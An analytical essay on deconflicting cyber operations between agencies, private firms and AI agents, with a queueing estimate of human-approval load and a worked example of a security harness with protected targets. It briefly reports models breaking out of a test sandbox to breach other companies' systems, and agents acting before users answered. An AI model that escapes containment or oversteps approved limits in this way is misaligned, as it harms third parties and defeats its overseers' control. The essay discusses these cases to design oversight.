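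A simplified calculation helps to separate the points in dispute. Suppose that closing a website is worth *g* for each day it stays closed, and that it stays closed for *d* days. Watching it would have been worth *v* per day for another *T* days, and closing it does harm *h* to outsiders. Closing it is then worthwhile only if

*g* × *d* > *v* × *T* + *h*.

One researcher said of the 2008 case that nobody can stop such activity for more than 24 or 48 hours. If the closure lasts two days and the CIA could have watched the site for another 180, each day of closure has to be worth more than 90 times as much as a day of watching, before counting the servers. It may well be worth that much if an attack on soldiers is imminent. The CIA maintained that the closure only drove the extremists to places where they were harder to monitor, which would make *d* small and the loss large.

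The harder problem is that the two sides measure value differently. The military was thinking of soldiers at immediate risk, and the CIA was thinking of plots it might uncover later. People can disagree about how to weigh one against the other even when they have the same facts.

An AI agent that comes across a target usually can't judge whether disrupting it would be worth the intelligence lost. The agent may be able to estimate the gain from disruption, but the other unit keeps the value of its intelligence secret, and the agent may not know that anyone is collecting any. More capable models won't solve this, because they can't infer an operation that has left no sign of itself. Someone who knows about both operations has to make the assessment or tell the agent in advance to stay away.

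The same choice arises when an intruder is on the defender's own network. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that it may be better to observe an intruder carefully while limiting its movements than to remove it at once. A security agent that immediately removes every intruder it finds would take that option away from its human colleagues.

### Quiet collection and noisy disruption

The NSA and US Cyber Command have to make this trade-off regularly, because the NSA collects intelligence from foreign networks and Cyber Command sometimes disrupts them. The Cipher Brief contrasts the NSA's stealthy work, which an enemy may never detect, with an operation in which Cyber Command "loudly kicks in the door" of an Islamic State computer. The enemy then learns that its network isn't secure and can change its codes. It may also warn others, so the loss of intelligence can extend to networks that the operation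 never touched.

Chesney (2012), in *Military Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*, explains why it is hard to keep the two kinds of work apart. The same code may be useful both for collecting intelligence and for causing an effect, so officials can't always classify it before someone uses it. Cyber Command and the NSA also share a site at Fort Meade in Maryland, some staff, and a single head. Many of the shared staff learn procedures for keeping their work for each organisation distinct, even when the actions could be identical. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, written at least a decade later, still describes one site and one head.

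A shared head can settle a dispute between the two organisations without a meeting between departments, but has no such authority over the CIA. If AI agents worked for both organisations, two instances of one model might take the same action with different permissions and for different purposes. The deployer would need to record which organisation each instance was acting for, because the action alone would not show this.

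Two operations can also interfere with each other even when they are technically compatible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a capability that draws an adversary's attention to a system where another American or allied capability had gone unnoticed. Both programs may run without errors on the same machine, so a check for conflicting changes, like those that protect shared files, would not detect the problem.

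### Who decides under US policy

Colonel Cole described deconfliction in 2016 as mainly an issue of authorities, and changes since then in US rules on cyber operations may make the issue harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* (2014) reported that the military's 2013 cyber manual required national-level approval for offensive operations. A secret directive from the Obama administration also required several agencies to approve any significant operation, according to former officials cited by the Congressional Research Service (2020). The process was slow, but people from different agencies looked at a plan before anyone carried it out.

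In September 2018 the White House replaced that directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is also secret. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a March 2020 speech that the memorandum allows the president to delegate well-defined powers to the defense secretary for time-sensitive cyber operations.

At about the same time, President Trump authorized the CIA to run its own cyber operations without further approval from the White House or the National Security Council, according to a 2020 news report discussed in *Covert Action and Cyber Operations*. Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020) adds that this authority named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as adversaries. The NSA and the military would presumably be working in those countries too.

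Delegation lets each organisation act faster, but it may also remove an occasion when someone would have compared the organisations' plans. Likewise, a deployer that gives all its AI agents more freedom has to find another occasion to compare what they are doing.

The military still has a procedure for these comparisons. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of Cyber Command is the Defense Department's focal point for deconflicting offensive operations with other agencies, and regional commanders must describe their plans to Cyber Command as early as possible. Any attempt to gain access to a target also requires coordination with the intelligence agencies. As focal point, the head of Cyber Command can make sure that the right people see a plan but can't overrule the CIA.

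The 2018 manual is probably out of date in some respects. The Pentagon issued a new edition in December 2022, but DefenseScoop reported that only people with a Defense Department access card can read it.

Coordination takes time even when everyone follows the procedure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that coordinating with other agencies often takes longer than coordinating within the Defense Department. Cyber Command found this during Operation Glowing Symphony, its 2016 campaign against the Islamic State group's online media, which involved the Justice Department, FBI, CIA, NSA and coalition partners. In documents published by the National Security Archive, the command complained that existing interagency processes couldn't meet the "speed, scale, and scope" that cyber operations needed. People ran that campaign, and AI agents would widen the gap between what operations need and what those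 processes can handle.

In their manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend deciding as much as possible in advance about targets that allow little time. Commanders can go further only on the military's own networks, where they can approve defensive actions that software carries out automatically when certain conditions occur. Someone still has to make sure that these actions don't interrupt essential work. These provisions are the closest the manual comes to rules for autonomous agents.

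In American law, the military and the intelligence agencies get their powers from different statutes, so two units could have lawful permission, under different authorities, to do incompatible things to the same machine. Brecher explains that a covert action requires the president to sign a finding that it is important to national security, normally with advance notice to the intelligence committees in Congress. A military operation needs only an execute order, which senior officers can issue. This order can authorise an action in advance, to take effect if particular circumstances arise.

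The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the January 2023 version expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities.

### Private firms and the National Coordination Center

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum dated 12 August, adds private companies to the organisations that run cyber operations on the US government's behalf. It sets up a programme for vetted American firms to act against foreign criminal groups. The National Coordination Center, created by a January 2025 executive order to coordinate work against such groups, will run the programme. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must coordinate with each other before either approves an operation.

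The companies propose operations, and the directors must review each one and approve it in writing before it begins. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private Sector Participation* (2026) stresses that the memorandum doesn't appear to authorise independent "hack back" operations, in which a company retaliates against whoever attacked it.

The memorandum gave the directors 60 days, until 11 October, to set up operating procedures that include "operational deconfliction" across federal law enforcement, the intelligence agencies and the Departments of State, the Treasury, War (formerly Defense) and Justice. The procedures must also contain an "adjudicatory framework", a way of deciding cases, that takes account of other government interests. These procedures come closer to what was missing in 2008 than a register would, because they provide for a decision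 as well as a check.

Both requirements refer to a classified annex, so the public can't tell whether a company's operation goes ahead if the CIA objects to it. The memorandum lists the government bodies that must deconflict but doesn't mention conflicts between two companies or between one company's AI agents. The directors could detect some of these conflicts because they see every proposal and companies must describe their targets on standard forms.

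Intelligence agencies may already be watching some of the groups that the companies want to disrupt. The memorandum tells officials to assume that a group isn't part of a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Criminal groups with hidden links to a government are likely to interest both a company looking for criminals and an agency looking for spies. The programme also allows both surveillance operations, which are meant to remain undetected, and effects operations, which disrupt or destroy something. One company's effects operation could therefore expose another's surveillance.

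A company that finds it has exceeded the approved limits, for example by unintentionally targeting a computer in the United States, must stop, minimise the consequences and immediately notify the center. The rule's examples don't include running into another American operation. An approval could add that as a limit, but the company would first have to recognise the other operation as American, which may be difficult if the people running it are hiding.

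This arrangement suits an operation whose targets people know in advance, but an AI agent may find new machines as it works. A broad approval would cover those machines without anyone having compared them with other operations, while a narrow one would make the agent stop and ask each time. Just Security pointed out that nothing in the memorandum excludes AI agents, so the directors may have to choose between broad and narrow approvals.

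### Rules proposed for autonomous agents

Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* lists unintended interference with other American cyber operations among the risks if the programme uses AI agents. None of the eight guardrails it proposes deals directly with deconfliction.

Several of the proposed guardrails could still help. A deployer could notice a collision through real-time monitoring, stop it by having operators restrict an agent or shut it down, and work out afterwards what had happened from logs that nobody can alter. Testing agents on simulated networks before deployment would also help if the tests included other friendly agents and human teams, which the proposal doesn't specify. A narrower set of permitted targets would leave fewer places to collide. The other guardrails are certification by senior officials, stronger penalties for companies that break the rules, and stricter reporting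 to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits.

Approval alone is not enough. In summer 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models in a sandbox when the models broke out and breached other companies' systems in pursuit of a narrow test task. Nobody at OpenAI had approved this. An official who approves an agent's plan can be less confident that the agent will keep to it than about the plan itself, so the deployer also needs limits that the agent can't remove.

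IAPS left open whether deconfliction needs technical or policy solutions, but it has proposals on who may authorise highly autonomous cyber agents, what rules they should operate under and how deployers should report incidents. These are general controls, but each could include a deconfliction measure. Authorisation could require a check for other friendly operations, the operating rules could specify what an agent should do when it meets one, and incident reports could include collisions that caused no harm. Reporting collisions may be the most useful addition at this stage, because nobody has published figures on how often they happen.

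A company whose security department controls all its agents fits what the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls the "singular governance" tier. A government usually doesn't, because its military and intelligence agencies have separate chains of command, even though outsiders may think of it as a single deployer. Controls that assume one governing body may therefore work within each agency but fail between agencies, as they did in 2008.

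### What human approval costs

Requiring a person to approve every disputed action, which seems like the safest rule, works only if the agents raise few enough disputes for people to handle. If a deployer has 1,000 agents, each agent raises one conflict a day, and a person needs ten minutes to decide each conflict, the decisions take about 167 hours a day, which requires 21 people on eight-hour shifts. At the same rate, a team of 10,000 agents like the one OpenAI used on a mathematical problem would need 209 people.

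Even 21 people aren't really enough. Over three shifts, they provide seven people at any time, who can decide 42 conflicts an hour, and the agents raise an average of 41.7. With almost no spare capacity, a queue forms whenever several conflicts arrive together, and it takes a long time to clear. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that conflicts arrive at random throughout the day and that decisions take ten minutes on average but vary a lot.

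| People on duty | People for three daily shifts | Average wait before someone takes up a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | About 3 hours |
| 8 | 24 | About 6 minutes |
| 10 | 30 | Under 1 minute |

One extra person per shift makes a large difference. These totals also assume everyone works seven days a week. With a 40-hour week, keeping eight people on duty takes about 34 employees.

However, conflicts between agents will often arrive in clusters. If a shared service fails, hundreds of instances may run into the same problem within a minute. Suppose all 1,000 agents raise an extra conflict at once. Eight people can decide 48 conflicts an hour, but about 42 ordinary ones arrive in the same hour, so the backlog shrinks by only about six an hour and would take more than six days to clear.

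Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge of this kind in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a person's confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

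The company had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and said it was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. The case shows that a rule that works for a small fleet can fail when a single event causes every vehicle to request the same check. It isn't evidence about deconfliction itself, because the cars weren't in dispute with one another.

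Waymo's remedy could work for other agents. If 300 instances are waiting because one database is down, a person should be able to make one decision that applies to them all. The software then has to group the 300 requests, which is easier if each request names the resource, the proposed action and the operation that action would disturb.

An agent that pauses while holding a lock makes other agents wait, and they may raise further conflicts, so an agent should normally release whatever it can before pausing. The harness has to enforce the pause, because most of the agents that reported a conflict in Xie and colleagues' tests interfered before the user could answer.

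Ten minutes may be enough to decide whether one agent can restart a server, but it would probably not be enough for a gain/loss assessment that needs information from two secretive agencies. Staff who decide 48 similar cases in a shift may also start approving them out of habit. They can focus on the difficult cases only if software settles most of the easy ones.

### One conflict worked through

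This hypothetical example illustrates how people and software could divide the decisions. A company's investigators have found an intruder on a file server and are secretly watching to learn how it got in. Only four people know about the investigation. The company's AI security agents, whose job is to disconnect intruders, haven't been told.

Before the investigation starts, the head of security makes three decisions:

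- **Priorities:** Protecting customers' data comes before investigations, and investigations come before routine work.
- **Protected targets:** Until Friday at 18:00, agents may read the file server's logs but may not disconnect or change it. The entry gives no reason and names a duty officer to contact. It allows one exception, which is that software may slow the server's outgoing traffic.
- **Default:** If nobody answers within 15 minutes and customers' data might be at risk, the software disconnects the server.

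At 02:10 on Thursday, a security agent detects someone copying files from a server at 100 megabytes a minute. It submits a request to disconnect the server, but the harness holds the request because the server is on the protected list.

The harness then applies the priorities. It would allow the disconnection if the company's records showed that the files contained customers' data, but if they showed that the files contained none, it would refuse and the agent would move on. The harness relies on the records rather than the agent's opinion because an agent eager to finish its task may conclude too quickly that customers are in danger. Here the files have no label, so the priorities don't settle whether to allow the disconnection.

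At 02:11 the harness pauses the action and calls the duty officer. The agent saves its evidence, releases its locks and starts on other work. The harness also slows the outgoing traffic to 2 megabytes a minute, so the intruder can copy at most 30 megabytes in 15 minutes instead of 1,500. However, the intruder may notice the change and realise that someone is watching.

The duty officer calls the lead investigator, who expects to find the intruder's second way into the network by 04:00. The files turn out to be old product manuals. If the company disconnects the server now, it saves some manuals, but the intruder learns about the investigation and can return by the other route. At 02:20 the officer decides to keep slowing the server's traffic until 04:00 and then disconnect it.

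The harness records this as a temporary rule. When a second security agent makes the same request at 02:40, it gets an immediate answer without another call to the officer. The rule expires at 04:00 so that it can't become a permanent exception that everyone has forgotten.

If the officer hadn't answered by 02:26, the harness would have disconnected the server. The head of security chose that default because the company can't get stolen customer data back, while investigators can often continue from saved logs. An intelligence agency might choose the opposite default and leave the server connected. A person should make this choice, because it depends on what the organisation is most willing to lose. It is better to make it before an incident than during one.

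Every team will be tempted to put its own systems on the protected list, and if most of the network is on it, the security agents can do very little. Each entry therefore needs an owner and an expiry date, and someone outside the team that added it should be able to challenge it.

It also depends on one person having authority over both sides. The head of security can overrule both the investigators and the people who run the agents. In the 2008 case, a protected list could have stopped the military's operation pending a decision, but only someone with authority over both the military and the CIA could have made that decision. An agent on a foreign network may also be out of contact when the people running another operation add their target to the list, and it will then miss the entry showing that they are there.
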